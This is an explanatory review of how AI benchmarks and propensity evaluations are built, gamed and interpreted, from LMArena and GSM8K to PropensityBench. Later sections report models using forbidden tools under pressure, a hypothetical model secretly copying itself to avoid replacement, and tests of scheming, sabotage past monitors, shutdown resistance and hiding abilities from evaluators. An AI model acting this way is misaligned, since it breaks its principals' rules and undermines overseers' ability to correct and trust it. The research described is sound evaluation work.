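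Developers had unequal access to that practice material. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 percent. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that any developer may test as many private versions as the site has room for. It also says its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024 and that Cohere itself tested nine such models.

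Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when Llama 4 was released, later said in an interview that Branford and Kraft quote that the model's results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. This goes further than picking one version that happened to score well, because no single model achieved all the reported scores.

After the criticism, LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions of a model in parallel, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. Singh and colleagues had gone further, asking it to limit private versions to, for example, three at a time and to publish every score permanently. In its first response, LMArena stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. The software developer Simon Willison objected that a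 company could still try dozens of versions and release whichever scored highest. Readers can see from a provisional label that a score may fall, but without the unpublished results they cannot tell how many versions the company tried.

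## What a narrow test can and cannot show

Suppose a model answers 90 percent of the questions on a chart-reading benchmark correctly, and its developer announces that it can read charts. The developer has inferred a general skill from the answers to one set of questions. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, divide this kind of inference into smaller ones, each with its own conditions. They adapt the method from psychological testing, where designers of intelligence tests must justify treating a score on some puzzles as a measure of intelligence.

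The most modest inference from a model's score on a chart benchmark is that the model would do equally well on new questions of the same kind. This holds if the model did not learn from the test questions and if those questions are a large enough random sample of their kind. A bolder inference is that the model would do well on other chart benchmarks, with different data and scoring rules. To conclude that the model can read charts, one must also argue that the questions capture what people mean by reading a chart, that they cover the charts people use, and that the scoring rule rewards good reading.

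### Where the reasoning fails

Some benchmarks do not define the skill they are meant to measure. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) describes an analysis of four tests for social bias in language models. The tests' designers had left terms such as "stereotypes" and "offensive language" unspecified. Nobody can check whether a test measures something its designers have not described. Companies add to the confusion by listing the same benchmark under different skills in their announcements.

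The questions may also be unrepresentative. Students sit the AIME mathematics competition without calculators, so its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) warn in *Measuring what Matters* that results on such problems would not predict how well models handle larger numbers.

Sometimes a model scores well by using a shortcut. Eriksson and colleagues cite a program that detected collapsed lungs in X-ray images with high accuracy. Most of the collapsed-lung images it had learned from also showed a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition, and the program was detecting the drain. Its performance fell by more than 20 percent when researchers removed the images with drains. A hospital would need such a program most for untreated patients, who have no drain.

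A test with good questions can still have a poor scoring rule. ImageNet's main task allowed five guesses per photograph but accepted only one label, although about 20 percent of the photographs have several plausible labels. Freiesleben and Zezulka give the example of a photograph labelled "miniature schnauzer". A program that guesses miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan gets full marks. If the dog is sitting in a street, standard schnauzer, giant schnauzer, mailbox, street sign and Irish terrier are all sensible guesses, but they score nothing.

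A benchmark's reference answers may also be wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that, of 99 closely checked physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, 16 had reference answers that were incorrect or made no physical sense.

### GSM8K as a worked example

GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school math word problems, shows how far one score can support a claim. Its designers say the problems need only basic arithmetic and are useful for probing a model's informal reasoning. Bean and colleagues examined how well the benchmark measures that reasoning.

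The designers say the problems are difficult because they require both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, but a single score cannot separate the two. If a model solves 70 percent of the problems, then 95 percent after someone rewrites them in short, plain sentences, most of its original errors were failures of reading. The problems also require arithmetic, so the designers gave their own model a calculator. Another team might not, and its score would then partly measure arithmetic skill.

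The questions in GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems, are fairly good. The designers had people write original questions from varied prompts and checked them before release. But when other researchers wrote a new set of similar problems, models did significantly worse, probably because GSM8K questions had leaked into their training data. GSM8K scores therefore overstate how well models handle new problems of the same kind.

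Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics. Anyone who uses it as evidence of general logical reasoning has to explain how that reasoning is related to grade-school mathematics.

### A review of 445 benchmark papers

Bean and colleagues also measured how often benchmark designers make this kind of argument. They started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and used keywords to find 2,189 that might introduce a language-model benchmark. GPT-4o mini reduced these to 522, and 29 experts then selected 445 and answered 21 questions about each.

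| What the authors did | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared it with benchmarks of similar skills | 35.2% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Chose at least some questions at random | 17.1% |
| Reported uncertainty or used statistical tests | 16.0% |

Of the definitions, 47.8 percent were contested, including that of "harmlessness", so only about 41 percent of all the papers tested something with a widely accepted definition. Fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query.

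A paper that offers no evidence of validity may still describe a valid test. The figures therefore show how often authors justified their benchmarks, not how many benchmarks are bad. The reviewers also had to make difficult judgements, and when two of them read each of 46 randomly chosen papers, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample leaves out tests that companies released without peer review.

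The review ends with eight recommendations. Designers should define the skill, keep unrelated demands, such as strict answer formats, from affecting the score, and choose representative questions. They should explain the limits of any data they reuse, check for contamination, report uncertainty and study the errors models make. Finally, they should argue explicitly that the test measures what they say it does. Bean and colleagues do not expect every benchmark to meet every recommendation, but they want designers to explain any omissions.

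Eriksson and colleagues, at the European Commission's research centre, looked at a wider range of problems. Starting from the paper by Raji and colleagues, they followed citations to gather about 110 publications that criticise benchmarks. This is a good way to collect objections, but it cannot show how common the faults are, because they were searching for criticism.

Critics often object that benchmarks neglect what users need. A study of clinical AI compared the tasks medical practitioners wanted help with to the available benchmarks, and found none for the most urgently requested tasks. Professional exams are also a poor substitute for professional work, since a lawyer's job is not to answer bar exam questions. Critics also object that most benchmarks show how often a model fails but not how it fails, although a regulator or a hospital may need to know both.

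### The complaint against broad benchmarks

Raji and colleagues mainly dispute the claim that a benchmark can measure general ability, although critics of narrow benchmarks sometimes cite their paper. Its title refers to a children's book in which a Muppet visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the whole wide world. The museum's rooms are arbitrary, and one contains only carrots. Raji and colleagues argue that adding rooms would not help, because no finite collection can represent everything.

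GLUE is a benchmark made up of nine language tasks. Its designers asked colleagues informally for suggestions, received 30, and discarded many for practical reasons such as licensing. The resulting tasks do not systematically cover the skills involved in understanding language. For example, they lack a proper test of negation. Yet when a Microsoft model beat the human score on GLUE's successor, the company called this "an important milestone toward general AI".

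The early DARPA tasks had a more limited purpose than measuring intelligence. A speech-recognition test only had to reflect the practical job of recognising speech. Raji and colleagues want benchmarks to return to "concrete, well-scoped and contextualized tasks". For broader questions, they recommend other methods, including audits and error analysis.

Average scores across narrow tests still need context. Raji and colleagues quote the machine-learning researcher Kiri Wagstaff, who points out that 80 percent accuracy might be enough for classifying irises, while someone about to eat a wild mushroom might want at least 99 percent. A model that scores 99 percent on irises and 80 percent on mushrooms has the same average as one with the scores reversed, but only the second meets that standard for mushrooms.

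On this view, the mistake is to use a narrow score to support a broad claim without further evidence, not to use a narrow test.

### What easy questions can reveal

Easy tests can reveal weaknesses that harder exams miss. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Google, has 544 questions that should be easy for people. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names or layout but require the same skill.

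Kelly and colleagues asked each of 18 models every question six times. They used the results to calculate the chance that a model would answer a question correctly once, the chance that it would do so four times in a row, and the chance that it would do so four times in a row on every question in a family, which takes 16 correct answers.

| Model | One try | Four tries at one question | All 16 tries at a family |
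|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

The top five models scored between 96 and 98 percent on one try but averaged only 85.8 percent on the strictest measure. Part of this drop occurs because a model must solve all four similar questions in a family instead of just one. GPT-6.2 Astra does almost as well on four tries as on one, so it must fail the same few questions nearly every time. If those questions were scattered at random among the families, it would get all four right in about 0.978⁴, or 91.5 percent, of the families, which is close to its actual 92.4 percent. Erratic answers to the same question therefore explain hardly any of its drop. Across all 18 models, however, Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall to questions that a model always fails and half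 to varying answers.

Errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction, accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers. An LLM judge classified the errors, and a second judge's classifications gave 72 percent. The share depends on the mix of questions, 58 percent of which include an image. An experiment that varied reasoning effort is stronger evidence that perception is a separate problem. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned less, its strictest score fell from 97.5 to 55.1 percent on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9 to 66.8 percent on vision tasks. Extra reasoning evidently helps little when a model has misread the image. An average over all the questions would have hidden this difference.

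The benchmark does not show how often models fail on everyday questions, because it includes only questions that at least one model had got wrong. The questions are not trivial for people either. Individual raters working without tools answered 90.8 percent of the original questions correctly, a lower score than the best models achieved on one try. Nobody measured whether people would get all 16 answers right.

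*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports a much larger gap on other visual tasks, such as counting tangled loops. In July 2026, three people averaged 96.1 percent, while the best of six models, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of 85 problems. This result is evidence that a visual test that people find easy can expose a weakness in models. It is weaker evidence of what models can see now, because companies have since released stronger ones.

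### Fields without tests of their own

Thousands of new benchmarks have not filled every gap. Chatelain, Ollion and colleagues (2026) argue in *BenCSSmark* that popular benchmark collections include few tasks from sociology, political science and related fields. Researchers in these fields produce dozens of carefully labelled datasets a year but rarely publish them in a standard format. They also tend to design categories for a single study. One researcher, for instance, built her own tool because no existing one could separate hateful messages to politicians from merely critical ones.

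A general test of text classification may be a poor guide to how well a model will do in social-science research. Identifying how a text frames an issue is a different task for today's social media posts than for early twentieth-century newspapers. Chatelain and colleagues have collected 27 French datasets from social-science projects and, whenever possible, kept the separate judgements of experts who disagreed about a label. They have an interest in the success of their own benchmark, but their examples show why a narrow test can be useful to people whose work isn't covered by the popular ones.

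### How much a new test adds

If models' scores on a new test closely follow their scores on existing ones, the new test adds little to a ranking. Researchers have studied this with correlations, where 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

Ilić and Gignac compared 591 models on twelve tests in 2024 and found an average correlation of 0.73, according to *One Capability or Many?* (2026). They also found that a general factor, a single underlying quantity that would explain why the scores move together, accounted for 65.6 percent of the variation, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 percent for 156 models on ten benchmarks.

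Not every pair of tests fits the pattern. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. But some of the study's correlations are based on as few as five models, so an odd result could be due to chance.

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, estimate how many separate things a group of tests measures. They divide the differences between models into independent components with shares λ₁, λ₂ and so on, which add up to 1, and calculate the effective dimensionality

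ED = 1 / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

ED would be 6 if six components were equally important, and 1 if one component explained everything. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages six benchmarks, the largest component has a share of 75.6 percent. If the other five divided the rest equally, ED would be 1 / (0.756² + 5 × 0.0488²), or about 1.7, the value Sha and Zhao report. The six tests therefore behave like about two independent ones. MMLU-Pro and the reasoning test BBH have a correlation of 0.96, so the average counts nearly the same information twice.

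Sha and Zhao consider a low ED a strength in a test meant to measure one thing, and a problem only when people treat the test as comprehensive. Labels are a poor guide to how broad a test is. A test of how models call software functions has 20 advertised categories but an ED of 1.5, while BigCodeBench, described simply as practical coding, has an ED of 29, though only eight or nine of its components stand out from chance.

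Redundancy also varies among tests of physical and spatial skills. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) finds that results on some of these tests are easy to predict from the others, while some tests add information of their own.

These findings weaken the strongest version of Raji and colleagues' argument. If scores on many tests rise together, a score on one of them is evidence about the others, even if nobody chose the tests systematically. But a correlation does not show that two tests measure the same skill. Among schoolchildren, height and vocabulary are correlated because both increase with age. Similarly, larger and better-trained models tend to do better at everything.

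The correlation between scores on two tests can reverse among similar models. Across the 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, scores on the mathematics test MATH and the reasoning test MuSR correlate at about 0.5. In a selected group of 188, the correlation is −0.64. Sha and Zhao attribute the difference to model size. Someone choosing between two models of similar size could therefore learn something from a test that looks redundant across the whole leaderboard.

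### One scale for many tests

Epoch AI relies on this shared pattern to merge many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Overview* says the index combines 41 benchmarks, so people can compare models over periods longer than a single test stays useful. The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, resembles one that educational testers use to compare students who took different exams. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

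score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. A steeper slope means scores rise faster as capability increases. Both tests in the following invented example have a slope of 0.1.

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | not tested | 130 |
| Y | 88% | 27% | 150 |
| Z | not tested | 73% | 170 |

Models X and Z have no test in common, but they can be compared through Y, which took both tests. Y's 27 percent on Test 2 gives that test a difficulty of 160, and Z's 73 percent then gives Z a capability of 170. In practice, Epoch AI estimates all the values together from many models. The units are arbitrary, like degrees of temperature. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, with medium reasoning effort, at 150.

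The formula assumes that a more capable model has a higher expected score on every benchmark, so it cannot describe systems with opposite strengths. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. The two tests would require opposite rankings of the person and the model on C. The index also depends on which tests Epoch AI includes, since a skill with many tests has more influence on the result. Epoch AI calls the work "just an early attempt in stitching AI benchmarks together".

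Another approach is to rate each question by what it demands. For GSM8K, Bean and colleagues suggest labelling how much reading comprehension and how much reasoning each problem needs, citing work by Zhou and colleagues as an example to follow. Suppose two problems both rate 2 out of 5 for reasoning, but one rates 1 for reading and the other 5. If a model solves most problems like the first and few like the second, its weakness is probably reading. Researchers could then combine questions from many narrow tests on the same scales, and use a new task's ratings to predict whether a model will manage it.

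Such predictions would depend on whether the ratings reflect what is difficult for a model. Human intuition may be a poor guide, because Kelly and colleagues found that people and models struggle with different things. Across 19 types of question, human and model accuracy were negatively correlated (−0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, and had little trouble counting objects, which was among the hardest tasks for models.

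## What a propensity evaluation measures

Difficulty ratings may help predict whether a model can do a task, but a model that can do a task may still not do it. Suppose a researcher shows two models 100 sales charts and asks how much sales grew. She then shows them the charts again with a false claim from a user, such as "Sales doubled, didn't they?" when the chart shows a rise of 40 percent. She wants to know how often each model flatters the user by agreeing.

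| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Charts read correctly without the false claim | 90 | 60 |
| Of those, charts on which the model accepts the claim | 27 | 6 |
| **Capability** (correct readings out of 100) | 90% | 60% |
| **Flattery** (claims accepted, out of charts it can read) | 30% | 10% |

Model A reads charts better and flatters more. The flattery score leaves out charts that a model misread the first time, because a model that agrees with a false claim about one of those could be misreading it again. If the researcher had counted only correct answers in the second round, A's skill at reading charts would have given it the higher score, 63 to 54, and hidden its flattery.

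### Why a rate is not yet a propensity

The 30 percent describes Model A's behaviour in one set of conversations. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, argue that capabilities and propensities are dispositions, meaning facts about how a system would behave under various conditions, including conditions that never arise. A wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever knocks it over. They define a capability as a disposition that varies with the demands of a task, such as the number of steps in a calculation. A propensity is a disposition that varies with incentives, such as how urgent a user's need seems or whether anyone appears to be watching. They write both as

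p(v | π, θ)

A propensity evaluation measures the probability of a behaviour v, given the relevant features of the situation, π, and the properties of the system, θ. To measure a disposition, a researcher keeps the system the same, changes π step by step and records how the probability changes.

Suppose Model A accepts 5 percent of false claims from hesitant users and 65 percent from users who say their job depends on the answer. A test with 80 hesitant users and 20 desperate ones would average 17 percent. Reversing the numbers would give 53 percent for the same model. The propensity is the whole relationship between pressure and flattery, and each average depends on the mix of users the researcher happened to include.

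A chatbot can also behave differently from the model inside it if the company tells it to be blunt or adds a filter that blocks certain answers. Voudouris and colleagues compare this to putting a fragile glass in a protective box. They also object to treating red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour, as a measurement of propensity. Red-teaming can show that a model will behave badly under some provocation, but not how readily it would do so in other situations.

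They illustrate the general problem with a cup of tea. Someone without a thermometer dips in eight makeshift indicators, including a piece of chocolate and a hand, and five of them react. Calling the temperature "62.5 percent" would have some meaning, because hotter tea would set off more indicators, but the number would change with different indicators.

The proposal is harder to carry out than to describe. Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a mature theory of which features of a situation matter, and they illustrate their method without running an experiment. Demands and incentives can also be hard to separate. A tight deadline, for example, makes a task harder and gives a model a reason to cut corners. They also introduce their own example as a measurement of honesty, but the behaviour they propose to count is giving forbidden advice.

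A plain rate can still be useful to a company whose customers resemble the users in the test, because it shows roughly how often the company's chatbot will flatter them. The same rate may not hold for other users.

### The ideal band

Test designers usually assume that more ability means more success. In item response theory, the standard mathematical theory of exams, the type of formula behind Epoch AI's index is written

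P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ is ability, b is difficulty and a is the slope. Raising θ always helps.

That assumption fails for a quality like caution. A reckless investor loses money, but so does one who never takes a sensible risk. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, therefore give each question an "ideal band", a range of propensity levels within which success is likely. Their formula multiplies two logistic curves:

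P(success) = A × σ(a′(θ − b_l)) × σ(a′(b_u − θ))

Now θ is the level of the propensity, and b_l and b_u are the lower and upper limits of the band. The first curve is close to zero when θ is far below the band, and the second is close to zero when θ is far above it. The other two symbols depend on r, which is half the width of the band:

r = (b_u − b_l) / 2

a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1

A = 1 / σ(a′r)²

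As before, a sets the steepness, and a′ makes the curves steeper for narrow bands. The factor A scales the result so that the chance of success reaches 1 in the middle of every band. At the limits of a band, the chance stays near one half (between 0.50 and 0.57 when a = 1). If b_u is infinite, the second curve equals 1 and the formula reduces to the ordinary one, so ability is the special case in which having more never lowers the chance of success.

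One of the paper's examples offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50 percent chance of $30 and a 1 percent chance of $500. On average the options pay $10, $15 and $5, so the second is best. Positive values of θ mean caution, negative values mean a taste for risk, and the band runs from −3 to 1. With a = 1, r is 2, a′ is about 1.65 and A is about 1.08. For a cautious model with θ = 2, the chance of choosing the best option is

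1.08 × σ(8.24) × σ(−1.65) ≈ 1.08 × 1.00 × 0.16 ≈ 0.17

| Caution (θ) | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|
| −4 | 17% |
| −3 | 54% |
| −1 | 100% |
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 54% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 3 | 4% |

The table also shows an oddity in the model. A neutral chooser (θ = 0) should pick the highest average payoff every time, but under the formula it does so only 90 percent of the time. A slightly reckless chooser does best, because the peak always lies in the middle of the band.

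A band contains more information than a single ideal level would. For example, a model that likes red things might have to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice, but if the blue pot holds $200, a much stronger preference still allows the right one. A question that demands perfect neutrality and one to which colour is irrelevant would both have an ideal level of zero, so that level alone would not distinguish them.

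Researchers find a model's θ by giving the model many questions with different bands and calculating which value of θ makes its pattern of successes and failures most probable. A model that does well when the upper limit is +2 and badly when it is 0 probably has a θ between 0 and +2.

### Testing the model

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested four propensities: a preference for red over blue, caution about risk, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on subjects one knows nothing about. They used AI tools to generate 1,412 multiple-choice questions, easy enough that ability should hardly matter. GPT-4.1 assigned each question a band using a rubric that described the levels from −3 to +3. The researchers tested ten models from six open-weight families, plus OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. Each model answered without special instructions and then under seven instructions,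 which ranged from extreme preference in one direction to extreme preference in the other.

The measured level usually followed the instruction. The correlation between instructed and measured levels was at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity. Introversion was the exception, with only 4 of 12 models reaching that correlation. These results show that the method can detect a tendency that a model was explicitly told to have, but they are weaker evidence that it can detect one nobody asked for.

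A single number for the attitude to risk of Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, would mean little without the instructions that produced it. The model scored as extremely risk-seeking (−2.79) without instructions, but as cautious (+1.33) when told to have no preference. When told to chase the biggest possible win, it scored −0.27, so it appeared to seek risk less than it did by default. The formula fitted its answers poorly under both instructions.

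Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also tested whether propensities help predict success on other tasks. They trained a program to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using ratings of the abilities the question demands, then added the question's propensity bands. They scored the program by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5. On 360 reading questions, half of them unanswerable from the text, adding the bands for ultracrepidarianism raised the average score from about 0.68 to 0.69.

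They repeated the experiment with six existing benchmarks, including questions from the SAT and the LSAT, the American law school admission test. When the program had to predict results on a benchmark it had not seen, the bands improved its accuracy by an average of 0.019, with gains for 10 of the 12 models. When it had trained on other questions from the same benchmarks, the gain was only 0.0015, which could easily be chance.

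Propensity information therefore helped a little where prediction was hardest. But the program received the questions' bands, not the models' θ values from the earlier tests, so the result supports the labelling of questions more directly than it supports the measured propensities.

### A battery of 28 propensities

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, October 2026) extended the method to 28 propensities, most of them borrowed from research on people. They include patience, the five main personality traits, narcissism, and values such as tradition and hedonism. Experts wrote a rubric for each. In the risk rubric, a mildly cautious chooser (+1) takes a guaranteed $100 over a 50 percent chance of $220. A chooser at +2 also turns down a 50 percent chance of $500, and one at +3 takes a guaranteed $950 over a 99 percent chance of $10,000.

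GPT-4o used the rubrics to write 8,376 questions, each meant to separate two neighbouring levels. GPT-5.1 then assigned a band to every question without being given the intended one. The two bands matched exactly for 30.5 percent of the questions, and both limits were within one level of the intended limits for 83.2 percent. Among the propensities with the largest question sets (420 questions each), exact agreement ranged from 6.2 percent for psychopathy to 62.1 percent for cooperativeness.

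Romero and colleagues take the second figure as a sign that the question sets are consistent. However, an error of one level is serious when a question is meant to distinguish adjacent levels. They also point out that the bands cannot be checked against an independent ground truth, since language models wrote the questions and assigned the bands from the same rubrics. They have not yet reported results for any model on the full battery.

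Every intended band extends to one end of the scale, so a single question can detect either too much of a propensity or too little, but not both. A set of questions can still locate a model between the two extremes. Some of the 28 propensities may also overlap. The battery tests valuing power and needing power separately because psychologists distinguish the two in people, but its designers say nobody yet knows whether the distinction holds for AI.

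### PropensityBench and the effect of pressure

Some tests have the simpler aim of counting how often a model does something its instructions forbid. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) contains 979 scenarios in four risk areas: cybersecurity, biological security, chemical security and self-proliferation, meaning an AI system's efforts to copy itself or extend its reach. Pairing each scenario with each of six kinds of pressure, such as a deadline or a financial loss, gives 5,874 tests. ICLR accepted the paper for its 2026 conference.

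In each scenario, the model works as an agent with a task and a set of simulated tools. One tool does the job safely, and another does it harmfully. The instructions forbid using the harmful tool and spell out the consequences. The safe tool always fails, returning a message that the fault lies elsewhere in the system. If the model has not used the forbidden tool, it receives up to 12 messages of increasing pressure from increasingly senior people. It has up to 12 turns before the first message and up to 12 after each one, for a maximum of 156. The score is the percentage of scenarios in which the model uses the forbidden tool at any point, averaged over the four areas.

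Without pressure, OpenAI's o3 used the forbidden tool in about 2.2 percent of scenarios. Most other models also had low rates, but Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, used it in about 57.8 percent. With pressure, the average across all models was 46.9 percent, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, at 79.0 percent. Companies have since released newer models, so these rates do not describe current ones.

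The comparison exaggerates the effect of pressure to an unknown extent, because models under pressure also have more opportunities. If a model had a constant 5 percent chance of using the forbidden tool at each of the 13 stages, it would do so in

1 − 0.95¹³ ≈ 49 percent

of scenarios, even if the messages had no effect. Chance of this kind is probably not the whole explanation, since Sehwag and colleagues found that many models gave in as soon as the pressure began. They could separate the two effects by sending another group of models 12 neutral reminders.

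Once the safe tool has failed, a model can finish the task only by breaking the rules, so the test measures what it does when the permitted method is broken, not which of two working tools it chooses. This is useful to know because tools do fail in real work. But the rate of rule-breaking may be much higher than in ordinary use, where the safe method usually succeeds. A model that gives up at once also gets a perfect score of zero, although Sehwag and colleagues separately measure how competently models use the tools.

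PropensityBench does part of what Voudouris and colleagues ask for. It defines levels of pressure in advance and raises the pressure step by step, so its results can be plotted to show how misuse changes as pressure grows. This plot is closer to a measurement of propensity than the single percentage is.

Changing the wording had one of the largest effects. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the forbidden tools harmless-sounding names, but kept their functions and the warnings about them the same, the rate for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8 to 59.3 percent. Someone who tested only the original names would have considered o4-mini fairly safe.

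### What questionnaires miss

An easier way to study propensities is to describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that the answers are poor evidence of how an agent would act. Anyone who treats them as evidence of safety must assume, first, that they carry over to the model's behaviour inside the software that gives an agent its information, tools and memory, and second, that behaviour in some situations carries over to others. The second assumption could fail if the model recognises a test, but the paper mainly disputes the first.

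In one invented example, a model working at an AI company learns that a safer version will replace it the next day. A questionnaire would state this in a few sentences, mention that the model could secretly copy itself, and ask whether it would do so. A real agent would see lunch plans, office chat, a fire-safety policy and a cheerful email about an upgrade. It would have to notice the relevant fact itself, and nobody would offer it a choice between two options.

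Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young identify four differences between answering and acting. An agent receives more and messier information, can do far more than pick an answer, has to respond to the results of its actions, and often uses the surrounding software to plan and remember. They cite experiments in which models refused harmful requests in conversation but often carried them out as agents. In another study, standard training made a badly behaved model behave well in conversation but not in agent tasks.

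PropensityBench offers some evidence that models' answers about a rule don't always match their behaviour. When asked, the models labelled the forbidden tools unsafe more than 99 percent of the time on average, and many still used them. However, recognising that a tool is unsafe is different from predicting one's own behaviour.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary. Some of it, such as the finding that tools help models answer more questions correctly, concerns capability and is only weak evidence about propensity. A questionnaire could also give the wrong rate for every model and still rank them correctly, as ImageNet's original test set did when researchers compared it with a rebuilt one. Testing this would require giving many models both a questionnaire and a matching set of agent tasks, then comparing the rankings.

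The criticism also applies to the ideal-band tests, because their questions describe a situation and list the options. Both research groups behind these tests say that agents need further study. The criticism applies only partly to PropensityBench, because models act over many turns. But its instructions still specify which tool is harmful and why, which few workplaces would do.

### Why a record is hard to define

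Reading more charts correctly is better, so a chart-reading leaderboard doesn't need a theory of what is desirable. A few propensities are similarly simple, such as willingness to help build a chemical weapon, where less is better. But a model can have too much or too little caution, agreeableness or confidence, and the right amount depends on the task. Voudouris and colleagues suggest that even honesty can be excessive in some situations.

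A benchmark designer can still rank models by how often each makes the right choice, but the order then depends on the mix of questions. For example, suppose one model is slightly reckless (θ = −1) and another is slightly cautious (θ = 1), and there are two kinds of question, with bands from −3 to 1 and from −1 to 3. By the formula above, each model always succeeds on one kind and about 54 percent of the time on the other.

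| Mix of questions | Reckless model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| 80 with band −3 to 1, 20 with band −1 to 3 | 91% | 63% |
| 20 with band −3 to 1, 80 with band −1 to 3 | 63% | 91% |

Either model could hold the record, depending on the mix of situations in the test. Unless the designer can explain why that mix matches the situations in which people will use the models, the record reflects the design of the test more than which model behaves better.

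New propensity tests are also easy to invent. The October battery places each of its 28 propensities in ten contexts, such as financial advice and cybersecurity, which would make 280 narrow tests if someone published each combination separately. Changing the user's tone, the kind of pressure or the name of a tool would produce many more. The o4-mini result shows that even changing a name can produce a finding large enough to report.

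Such variations are valuable when one team runs them on the same models and keeps everything else fixed. The results then show how behaviour depends on the situation, which comes closer to measuring a propensity than separate studies do. Having 20 teams each publish one variation produces more papers, but if they use different models, instructions and scoring rules, readers cannot tell which difference caused the results to change.

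## How far propensity tests have multiplied and whether they agree

If the rewards for publishing new benchmarks affect propensity tests as they affect capability tests, the number of tests should grow quickly, authors should often describe their test as the first of its kind, and other researchers should seldom use it. Tests that share a name should also often give conflicting results, because each team chooses its own questions, pressures and scoring rules.

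Finding all four signs would not prove that researchers write these tests to get published, since any young field might show them. But if the signs are missing, there is little for publication incentives to explain.

### How many tests measure a propensity

No survey gives a total for propensity tests, so any estimate has to come from surveys of wider fields. The most useful is *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026), which found 40 agent safety benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026 and sorted them by where the danger comes from. The last column of this table roughly summarizes what the tests in each group measure.

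| Source of the danger | Benchmarks | What the tests mostly measure |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious text or data in the agent's surroundings | 13 | Resistance to attack |
| Interaction with other agents | 9 | A mixture |
| The task or its incentives, with no attacker | 8 | Care with hazards, or willingness to break rules |
| The agent's own tendencies | 6 | Mostly propensity |
| A user's harmful request | 4 | Refusal |

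Of the 40 tests, 17 measure refusal or resistance to attack, and six measure something like a propensity. Two of those six, RepliBench and SHADE-Arena, are largely about capability. RepliBench tests whether an agent can copy itself to other computers, and SHADE-Arena tests whether it can carry out sabotage without a monitor noticing. The other four are PropensityBench and three tests that cover misaligned behaviour in general, scheming, and resistance to being shut down. Some of the eight tests based on incentives also belong with these four. ODCV-Bench, for example, gives an agent a performance target at work and records whether it breaks legal or ethical rules to reach it.

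Refusal is also a tendency in the broad sense, so whether refusal tests count as propensity tests depends partly on definitions. But refusal tests measure what a model does when a user requests something harmful, while tests of scheming and shutdown measure what it does when nobody has requested harm.

The evidence is less clear for deception. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) classified 50 benchmarks and found that 29 (58 percent) test "behavioral" deception, meaning misleading answers, such as invented citations or agreement with a user's mistake, that are a side effect of training. Shi and colleagues call tests of "strategic" deception nascent. These tests look for misleading answers that a model selects because they serve a goal, such as hiding an ability from evaluators.

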